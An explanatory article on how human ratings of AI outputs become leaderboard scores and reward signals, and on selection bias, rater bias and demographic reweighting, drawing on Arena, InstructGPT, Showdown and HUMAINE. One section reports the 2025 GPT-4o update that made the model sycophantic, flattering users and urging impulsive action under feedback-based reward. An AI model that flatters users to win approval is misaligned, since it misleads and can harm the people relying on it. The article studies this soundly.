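# Selection and rater bias in human ratings of AI outputs, and whether the raters can themselves be rated

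## How human judgments become scores and training signals

Human ratings of AI outputs are people's judgments of how good an AI model's answers are. Developers train models on these judgments, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. A rater may be a paid annotator, a member of a survey panel, a volunteer or an ordinary user of a product. All the people whose ratings enter one dataset or ranking form its rater pool. Ratings depend not only on the answers but also on who the raters are, what instructions they had, what they like apart from quality, and how carefully and honestly they answer. Some researchers therefore rate the raters too, using a rater's record or a review of the work to estimate how far to rely on that person's judgments. Such an estimate is a meta-rating. How much it can recover depends on what information is kept when a judgment is turned into a number.

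### One comparison, from prompt to label

The best-known public leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. University researchers opened it in spring 2023, and it had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting, then picks a winner, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

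In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, preferred this method to numerical grades because a large crowd of strangers will not apply a grading rubric in the same way. One person's seven out of ten may be another's five, but raters don't need a shared scale to choose the better of two answers.

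There is some evidence that raters' comparisons can stay stable while their absolute standards drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

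That stability comes with a loss of information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters say how much better one answer is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

### From labels to a ranking

A pile of wins and losses becomes a ranking through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in sports. Each competitor gets one score, s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability of a win:

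P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_A - s_B)))

When two scores are equal, the predicted probability of a win is 50%. As the gap widens, the higher scorer's probability of winning rises towards 100% without reaching it. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

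Suppose model A wins 64% of its decisive votes against model B. Solving the formula for the gap gives s_A - s_B = ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575. Leaderboards usually report such gaps on the Elo scale used in chess, which multiplies the natural-log gap by 400/ln(10), or about 173.7, so this gap becomes about 100 points. Arena reports its scores on this scale, with 1000 added, and describes the conversion as purely cosmetic.

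LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes an example that ranks models from mid-2025. Only 63 points separate the top model (1124) from the tenth (1061). On the 400-point scale, that gap means the top model would win 59% of the time, so the two would tie if nine voters in a hundred changed sides. The example loads only three columns of data (the two models compared and the winner), none of which identifies the voter.

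### From labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses the same formula. It trains a model towards outputs that raters are predicted to prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method at OpenAI to a general text assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps.

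First, contractors (the team hired about 40) wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its prediction of how much raters would like that answer. For each pair, training reduces the loss

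-log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the contractor preferred and y_l the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with answers in place of players. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Leaderboards and reward models differ in how much data supports each score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that Arena had about 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical training set, each answer is compared only once, with one other answer, so the reward model has to infer a score from features of the text. An odd vote has little effect on a leaderboard because each model receives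 thousands of others. In reward modelling, only votes on similar texts can offset it, and the network can learn from the text a preference that many raters share, such as a liking for bullet points. Rankings add to the problem because a contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons that all reflect one person's taste.

### A model with no term for the rater

The Bradley-Terry formula contains two scores and nothing else. Replace one rater by another and its prediction stays the same, so every rater is interchangeable with every other. Sun and colleagues work out what one has to believe for this to be right. Let rater k perceive the quality r of each answer through a personal bias b. The rater then picks answer 1 when

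r_1 + b_k1 > r_2 + b_k2

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of picking answer 1 if the difference between the rater's two biases is drawn anew at each comparison from a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve centred on zero). This assumption treats the rater's bias as random noise.

Raters' biases need not be independent from vote to vote or average to zero. Suppose the whole pool favours longer answers by an amount β per unit of length L. The probability of a win then depends on (r_1 - r_2) + β(L_1 - L_2), and the fitted score is r + βL. More votes estimate that sum more precisely without separating quality from length bias. If β(L_1 - L_2) is 0.575, two models of equal quality end up 100 Elo points apart.

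If a fifth of the voters in the earlier example were careless and clicked at random, the 64% win rate would fall to about 61% and the lead would shrink from 100 points to 79, but the order would stay the same. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, but they used the same rate for everyone.

The score does not show whether the pool of raters is divided. A win rate of 64% for A may mean that every rater prefers A 64% of the time, or that 64% of raters always prefer A and the other 36% always prefer B. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce the observed win rates, the fitted scores produce the closest win rates the formula allows. Pairs that are compared often get more weight in the fit. The result approximates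 the pool's average behaviour, which may not match that of any individual rater.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a separate reward function for each annotator, but an algorithm that returns only one for all of them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) similarly objects that leaderboards use averages as if users all wanted the same things. Some versions of the model have parameters for individual raters, and *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits one to clinicians' annotations, but these versions are not standard.

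Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their raters were interchangeable. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on contractors whose labels were in the training data. Raters within that team were therefore close to interchangeable. But the team was small, mostly English-speaking, and had passed a screening test, so the result is weak evidence about other raters.

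### A dataset as a product of choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities: which prompts come up, which pair of answers each prompt gets, and which label the pair gets. Their formula, too, has no factor for the rater. With one added it reads

Pr(rater) × Pr(prompt | rater) × Pr(answer pair | prompt) × Pr(label | answer pair, prompt, rater)

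On Arena, the effects of rater and prompt are hard to separate because voters write their own prompts, so a change in who votes also changes the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues separated the two by taking most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's API and having contractors rate the responses, but the contractors had to guess what the customers had wanted.

The third factor, the set of answers raters are shown, limits the preferences they can express. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had identical instructions. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models, which often differed in whether they engaged with a sensitive question at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content. If both answers in every pair are equally secular, for example, no group of raters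 can express a preference on that point.

Everything that happens inside a rater's head sits in the fourth factor. The three-factor version averages over it, with weights set by who happened to turn up. An average of this kind can move although no individual has changed, simply because different people came. It can also move because the same people judge differently. Chen and colleagues could check which, since the Arena log carries an identifier derived from each voter's network address. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the same voter's "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month, so turnover in the crowd cannot be the whole explanation. (A network address is not quite a person, and several people may share one.)

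### Four reasons for the same vote

Suppose a developer building an assistant for phone users asks raters which of two answers is more helpful. Both answers say how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One takes two sentences, while the other gives the same facts and adds five paragraphs on bacteria and reheating. Four raters choose the longer one.

Ana, a food scientist who rates answers as a hobby, reads both answers, and the long one serves her better. Half the raters in the pool resemble her, but few phone users do. The error comes from the composition of the pool, not from her vote. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the raters, or the cases they rate, differ from the people or cases the ratings are supposed to represent.

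Ben is a typical phone user who takes length as a sign of effort. He would have picked the long answer even if its five paragraphs had repeated the first two sentences. His preference is an example of rater bias, a systematic tendency to favour a feature the rating was not meant to measure.

Chloe, a rater in a hurry, clicks on the right-hand answer, but tomorrow she might click on the left. Her vote is rater noise, which is variation that follows no stable preference. It would also be noise if she had read carefully and had no preference.

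Dev cooks for a small child and wants an answer that gives the reasons behind the rule. His neighbour, who has the same phone and is just as patient, wants a two-sentence answer. Both belong to the population the developer has in mind, both understood the question, and both would answer the same way next week. They legitimately disagree about what is helpful, so it would be a mistake to treat either preference as an error.

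In the vote log the four are identical. Telling them apart takes something from outside it.

| Source of variation | Factor it enters | What would reveal it | What more votes from the same pool do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias (Ana) | Rater; also prompt and answer pair | Ratings from people, or on cases, that the dataset missed | Make the wrong figure more precise |
| Rater bias (Ben) | Label | The same content with padding added or removed | Nothing, if raters share the leaning; opposite leanings can cancel |
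| Rater noise (Chloe) | Label | The same question, asked again later | Average it out, though scores stay too close together |
| Legitimate disagreement (Dev) | Label | Repeated, informed answers from many people in the target population | Measure the split better without removing it |

Datasets often lack the repeated labels that such checks need. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money they had only one contractor label most comparisons. The disagreements in the other 27% could come from Chloes, Devs or both, and nobody can tell which from single labels.

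### Biased relative to what

Bias is the difference between what a pool's ratings show on average and what the target population (the people whose judgment the ratings are supposed to represent) would say about the target quality. Calling ratings "biased" therefore has no meaning until someone names the population and the quality. Ana would have been an ideal rater if the developer had been building the assistant for food scientists, and Ben would have followed his instructions correctly if he had been asked to choose the answer that looks more thorough.

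In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena promises that scores "remain unbiased" however often it chooses to show each model. It relies on a correction, described by Chiang and colleagues, that weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair of models, so that the scores reflect an even mix of pairings. "Unbiased" is a reasonable description of how the scores handle the choice of pairs, but it doesn't mean that the people who vote are representative of anyone else.

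Refusals are a harder case. Movva and colleagues find that on Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, with length held constant. But in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. The Arena votes are good evidence of what visitors would rather receive, but many of them are errors if the target quality is safety. Relabelling them is right for a measure of safety, though it would distort a measure of visitors' preferences. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful Arena examples for safety, and report a 37% gain in safety on a standard test of reward models, with no loss in general performance.

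The InstructGPT project used two standards for judging responses to harmful requests. It put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluations, so a contractor's vote for the compliant answer could be correct in one phase and wrong in the other. Ouyang and colleagues also list whose preferences went into the model: contractors mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and customers from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI's own employees. They claimed to have aligned the model to this group, but not that it was the right group to choose.

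## How raters are recruited and who chooses to rate

Most raters come through one of four routes. Developers hire annotators through data vendors, researchers recruit participants from survey panels, volunteers vote on Arena and similar sites, and users of a product click thumbs up or down under an answer. The route largely determines who can rate, who keeps rating and who writes the prompts.

| | Vendor annotators | Panel participants | Arena volunteers | Product users |
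|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Applicants for rating work | People registered for paid studies | Any visitor | Any user |
| Who does not get in | Applicants who fail a test or lack a credential | People whose group has filled its quota | No entry test | No entry test |
| Who stays | Those the client keeps on | Those who keep accepting studies | Those who like comparing models | Those who keep using the product and bother to click |
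| Pay | Usually by the hour | Usually a fee per study | Free use of the models | None |
| Who chooses the prompts | Mostly the client | The researcher, who may let participants write their own | The voter | The user |

### Annotators hired through vendors

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's researchers found candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened the candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how often these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Lastly, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. The researchers asked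 this because they wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. These were soft cut-offs, and the final choice was a matter of judgment.

A candidate can fall below 75% agreement with the researchers by being careless or by consistently preferring a different sort of answer, and candidates of both kinds can get the same score. This is harmless if the ratings are meant to represent the researchers' judgment, but if they are meant to represent users' judgment, the test rejects some people who share users' tastes where those tastes differ from the researchers'.

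However, the screened contractors agreed with each other less often (72.6% of the time) than did members of a second group (77.3%), whom the researchers hired from the same vendors without the test.

Information about the team comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Nearly nine in ten also said the pay was fair, but this may not reflect the whole team's view, since about half did not reply and contractors with a grievance may have been less willing to fill in the client's questionnaire.

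The contractors also had some influence over which cases were rated. The researchers told them to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear and, generally, evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Skipping keeps out guesses, but it also underrepresents the prompts that are hardest to interpret or judge, compared with real use.

Some developers have since moved from general annotators to paid specialists. In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 members of its annotation team, according to a Business Insider report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. Most of those laid off were "generalist AI tutors", and the company said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. The Decoder reports that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, supposedly to determine their future roles.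 xAI advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour for its tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). The promised expansion may not have lasted, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that the company stopped hiring specialists less than a year later.

The growth of vendors that hire experts is better evidence of a wider shift. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe companies that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. One of them, Handshake, began as a job site for college graduates, and its gross annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. A competitor, Mercor, pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including cooks and osteopaths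 as well as lawyers and doctors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Only some gig workers earn $1,000 an hour, and the 30,000 are people who train models in general, so neither number shows how many experts compare answers or what they typically earn.

A doctor can catch a wrong dose that a general annotator would miss, which is a good reason to pay her more. But if the target population is patients, she may, like Ana, the food scientist in the rice example, find an answer clear that would confuse them. Doctors who sign up for hourly work online also may not be typical of doctors in general.

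### Participants on research panels

A research panel is a list of people who have agreed to take part in studies, usually for pay. A researcher can draw a stratified sample from it by dividing the target population into groups, for instance by age and sex, and recruiting a set number of people from each. The researcher can also give everyone the same prompts. *HUMAINE*, an evaluation framework from the panel company Prolific, uses recruited, stratified samples because sites that let anyone vote are likely to overrepresent tech-savvy people.

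Quotas help panels correct one kind of selection bias, the wrong mix of groups, but the people recruited from each group may still not be typical of it. For example, a quota for people over 65 is filled by people over 65 who take paid studies online. They may well be more comfortable with software than others their age, and the sample will still meet every quota.

### Volunteers on Arena

Arena had 3 million votes in early 2025. On 29 June 2026, its co-founder and chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had reached over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month. The Next Web (2026) reported more than 10 million submitted evaluations the same day. Arena's own count is the better source for its votes, but neither page reports how many people cast them.

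Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy, since voting is how the site represents people. Unlike an election, however, Arena has no roll of eligible voters, because nobody has defined whom its voters are meant to represent. Without a roll, nobody can calculate the turnout or see who did not vote.

According to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a late 2025 podcast interview with co-founder Angelopoulos, 25% of LMArena's users do software for a living and half are logged in. That share of software workers is far higher than in the general population. The figure covers all users, and frequent voters may differ from the average visitor. The notes also suggest that people visit because they enjoy trying unreleased models under code names, and that accounts with a saved chat history helped bring them back.

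LMArena does not pay its voters. It argued in June 2025 that this makes the votes better, because they come from genuine interest, and that its voters include experts whom labelling firms could not hire. The first claim is plausible, since an unpaid voter gains nothing by rushing through a hundred comparisons. But people interested enough to compare chatbots for free are unusual, and they may have unusual tastes, such as a dislike of refusals. LMArena says around 70% of the prompts voters write each month are new, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare a model for them, but new prompts don't make the sample more representative if the same kind of visitor writes them.

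Most conversations on the site probably end without a vote. The June 2026 totals amount to one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although this ratio is rough because some conversations take place outside the anonymous battles and one conversation may produce several votes. LMArena tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure which answer is better. This is sensible advice, but it affects the scores even when visitors' opinions of the models stay the same. Suppose that out of 100 visitors, 40 clearly prefer model A, 20 clearly prefer model B and 40 can hardly tell them apart. If everyone has to choose and the unsure visitors split evenly, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points. If the unsure visitors leave without voting, A wins 67% and leads by 120 points.

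### Scale's alternative

In September 2025 Scale AI opened a competing leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) criticises the popular leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and offers "representative rankings" based on users from more than 100 countries. These users are contributors on Scale's Outlier platform, who first came for paid AI training work. Scale gives them a free chat app, Playground, which occasionally asks them to compare two answers. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Gu, a product manager at Scale, describes voting as "voluntary and unpaid" and says contributors see free access to the models as a perk because it would typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

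That workforce is not very representative of the general public. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 88.6% of users have a college degree and 56.6% an advanced or professional one. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Asia supplies 32.3% of them, North America 25.0% and Europe 20.4%. Scale can at least publish this breakdown because it verifies its users and allows each person one account. It also uses the information to rank models separately by country, age or education. Readers can therefore look up the preferences of users over 50, but, as with panels, the people who joined Outlier may not represent others their age.

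Showdown also differs from Arena in that users can skip a comparison only before either answer appears, so their decision to take part cannot depend on those answers. If those who agree then vote, this prevents the distortion in the example of the 40 unsure visitors. The decision can still depend on who the user is and how busy they are.

Because the comparisons interrupt ordinary chats, many prompts are open questions, small talk or requests to generate text. Coding makes up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%. About 60% of participants have voted in three comparisons or fewer, and people who have voted in fewer than 20 account for 95.3% of all comparisons, so a few very active participants do not decide the ranking.

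Showdown is much smaller than Arena. In March 2026 Scale AI listed 26 models with 7,400 to 23,800 votes each. Each comparison involves two models, so the total is roughly 170,000 comparisons, about one for every 500 votes on Arena. Arena's scores are therefore more precise, but they may be no closer to what a target population thinks.

### The size of the error

Let Y be the rating a person would give if asked, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Let R be 1 if the person takes part and 0 if not. The organiser wants E[Y], the average over the whole target population, but observes E[Y | R = 1], the average among those who took part. Since only people with R = 1 contribute to the product YR,

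E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1)

The covariance of the rating and taking part measures how far the two go together, and by definition it is

Cov(Y, R) = E[YR] - E[Y] P(R = 1)

Dividing this by P(R = 1) and substituting the first line gives the selection error:

E[Y | R = 1] - E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

If taking part is unrelated to the rating, the covariance is zero and even a small sample is right on average. If people who like an answer are more likely to take part, the average is too high, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not lower it, because the formula does not include the number of people. The formula covers all four routes. For InstructGPT, a person had R = 1 if they were available for contract work and passed the researchers' test.

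Of the ways to collect ratings, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers give the least control over who rates. Nobody recruits or pays the users, and each one decides whether to click after reading the answer. The advantage is that the prompts are real tasks from the people the product serves. OpenAI gives no click rates for ChatGPT, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40% of users like a flattering answer and 60% do not. If 4% of those who like it click thumbs up and 1% of the others click thumbs down, a million users produce 16,000 thumbs up and 6,000 thumbs down. The feedback then shows 73% approval, although only 40% of users like the answer.

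The formula gives the same result. The chance of taking part is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.022, the covariance is 0.016 - 0.4 × 0.022 = 0.0072, and 0.0072/0.022 is about 0.33, the gap between 40% and 73%. With 22,000 clicks, the 95% margin of error is only 0.6 points either way, so the figure would look very reliable. Only the ratio between the two response rates matters, so raising them to 40% and 10% would still give 73% approval. If the rates were reversed, so that annoyed users were four times as likely to click, measured approval would fall to 14%.

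The developer cannot work out the true share of users who like the answer from the clicks alone. The log gives only the share of all users who clicked up (1.6%) and the share who clicked down (0.6%), but there are three unknowns: the share of users who like the answer, how often those users click, and how often the others click. The same log would appear if 73% of users liked the answer and everyone clicked at the same rate. Without a further assumption, the true share could be anything from 1.6% to 99.4%. To narrow that range, the developer needs information about the people who did not click, such as from a survey of randomly chosen users in which most of them answer.

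Comparing two versions of a model does not automatically cancel the error. Suppose 60% of users like a plainer answer, and users have a 2% chance of rating it whether they like it or not. Its approval in the feedback is then 60%, which is 13 points below the flattering answer's, even though fewer people like the flattering answer. The errors cancel only if each user is as likely to rate one version as the other, which is unlikely when one answer delights some users.

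### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o was released on 24 and 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, which changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

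User feedback was one of several causes. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI writes that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

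OpenAI made a separate mistake in deciding to release the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that governed release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers inside the company said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later said was wrong.

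The episode may not be a real-life version of the 73% example, because OpenAI does not say that the people who clicked differed from those who did not. The A/B test also drew on usage patterns, which come from everyone in the test, including those who never click. OpenAI does not publish separate results for thumbs and usage. A general liking for agreeable answers explains what OpenAI describes at least as well as selection does.

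Timing is another possible explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may sincerely approve of an answer and regret following it a few days later. Collecting an immediate rating from every user would have removed the selection error but still recorded that initial approval.

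The expert testers were far less representative than the users in the A/B test, yet they gave the better warning. They were checking whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended rather than whether people liked it. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgments block a release even when the A/B test looks good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an extra, opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try a model before release and comment on it directly. Those testers will again be people who chose to take part.

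## When the demographic make-up of the raters changes the result

The demographic make-up of a rater pool biases the result only when a group is over-represented and also judges differently from the rest. Scale AI's Showdown users are mostly young, but this doesn't bias the ranking if 60-year-olds prefer the same models. Young and old raters can also disagree without biasing the result, as long as each age group has its proper share of the pool.

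Suppose the target population consists of two groups, X and Y. Group X prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and group Y does so 30% of the time. X makes up 80% of the rater pool but only 40% of the target population. In the pool, A's share of the votes is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

In the target population it would be

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The winner changes. On the Elo scale, A goes from 85 points ahead to 28 points behind. The error is the gap in representation multiplied by the gap in judgment:

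(0.8 - 0.4) × (70% - 30%) = 16 percentage points

The demographic make-up of the raters causes no error if it matches that of the target population, or if the demographic groups rate outputs the same way. Neither a survey of who the raters are nor a study showing that groups disagree is therefore enough on its own to show that a ranking is wrong.

### Correcting the mix by weighting

Post-stratification reweights ratings so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the example, a rater from X gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a rater from Y gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. In a pool of 1,000, the 800 people from X then count as 400 and the 200 from Y count as 600. This lowers A's share to 46%.

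Weighting makes the result less precise, because 200 people now decide 60% of it. The 1,000 ratings give the same margin of error as 500 from a pool with the right mix, about 4 points either way, which is not quite precise enough to rule out a tie.

Post-stratification needs no new ratings, but the organiser must know which group each rater belongs to. Arena's example data do not identify the voter, so nobody could reweight those votes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They advise developers to define the target population, recruit by quota through several channels, and record raters' backgrounds so that they can weight the ratings later. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, who reports that the developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds or training since 2022.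 Outsiders therefore cannot check the mix of those pools or correct for it.

### HUMAINE and the effect of age

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used post-stratification to rank 28 models in the HUMAINE study. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK through the panel company Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The 22 recruitment strata were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to an age, an ethnic and a political stratum at once.

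Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. This produced 119,890 judgments, five for each of about 24,000 comparisons.

Twenty-eight models form 378 possible pairs, and each stratum had only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, about five to seven per pair. Petrova and colleagues therefore did not rank the models separately for each stratum. They fitted one hierarchical version of the Bradley-Terry model to all the data, in which a model's score depends on who is rating it:

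score of model i for a rater = θ_i + (u_i,age + u_i,ethnicity + u_i,politics)/√3

Here θ_i is the model's general score, and each u measures how much more or less the rater's age band, ethnic group or political group likes the model than average. Let η be the difference between two models' scores for one rater. The probabilities of a win for A and of a tie are

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(-η) + ν)

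P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(-η) + ν)

where ν is larger for qualities on which people often call a tie.

The fitting procedure also estimates how much groups typically differ on each trait, and it pulls every u towards zero by an amount based on that estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A few odd votes from a small group then have little effect on its estimated taste, because the estimate also draws on everyone else's votes. For the final ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, which is post-stratification applied to scores instead of votes. They describe the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political weights must have another source.

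Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement between groups by averaging the difference between a model's rank in each group and its overall rank, across all models and groups. The average difference was 2.8 places when raters were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants called more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest.

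Since Showdown's pool is young, these results suggest that its overall ranking may place models like Magistral too high. But a shift in rank is a poor measure of how strongly people disagree. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in score could move one of them several places. In the mid-2025 Arena example, places in the top ten were about seven Elo points apart. At that spacing, a shift of 2.8 places is about 20 points, the difference between a 50% and a 53% win rate. HUMAINE's models may be spaced differently, and chance probably accounts for part of every shift. Chance is less likely to explain why age moved ranks about twice as far as the other traits did, because the strata were of similar size.

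The shifts in rank may also come from what people asked. If older participants asked more health questions and younger ones more homework questions, the ranks could differ even if everyone had the same taste in answers. The ranks alone therefore don't show that older people like a different kind of answer. Weighting by age is still right for ranking models in ordinary use, because older users will bring their own questions there too.

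All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to samples like these. The company benefits if developers believe that demographic sampling matters, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis. Petrova and colleagues released the data, so others can do this.

### Who asks what, and who values what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that groups do bring different questions. Its 1,500 participants, also recruited through Prolific, were born in 75 countries. For the UK and the US, the researchers used samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas that gave each region a similar share.

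These quotas broaden the sample but don't make it representative of the world's population, since regions with very different populations count about equally. The UK and US samples also tilt the dataset towards those two countries. Kirk and colleagues report that participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all of them speak English. They also found that even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed relative to recent census figures.

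Participants held 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked each person for two on any subject, two about something that reflected the person's values and two about something controversial in their community. They grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics, which covered 70% of the prompts, and estimated how well gender, age, birth region, ethnicity, religion and the type of conversation predicted each topic. Some groups were significantly more likely to raise certain topics, but every topic attracted people from varied backgrounds. The type of conversation also had a significant effect. A dataset's mix of prompts therefore depends partly on who the raters are and what researchers ask them to discuss.

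A study of taste has to give everyone the same prompts. Meta researchers Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in a survey of 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race.

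Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as a request for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers. Most sets of answers varied along one of two value dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Each set contained one answer at each end, a balanced answer and a model's default answer. The researchers scored the chosen answers 0, 0.5 or 1, left out choices of the default, and averaged the scores for each person.

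People differed widely within every country, but the averages were similar across countries. On these prompts, changing the mix of countries in a rater pool would therefore barely change the average on either dimension. Disagreement among raters matters for post-stratification only if the groups being reweighted differ on average.

The same two dimensions do separate countries in the World Values Survey, but its questions are about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that countries were similar in their study because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A developer therefore can't assume that a cultural difference found in a social survey will appear in ratings of travel advice.

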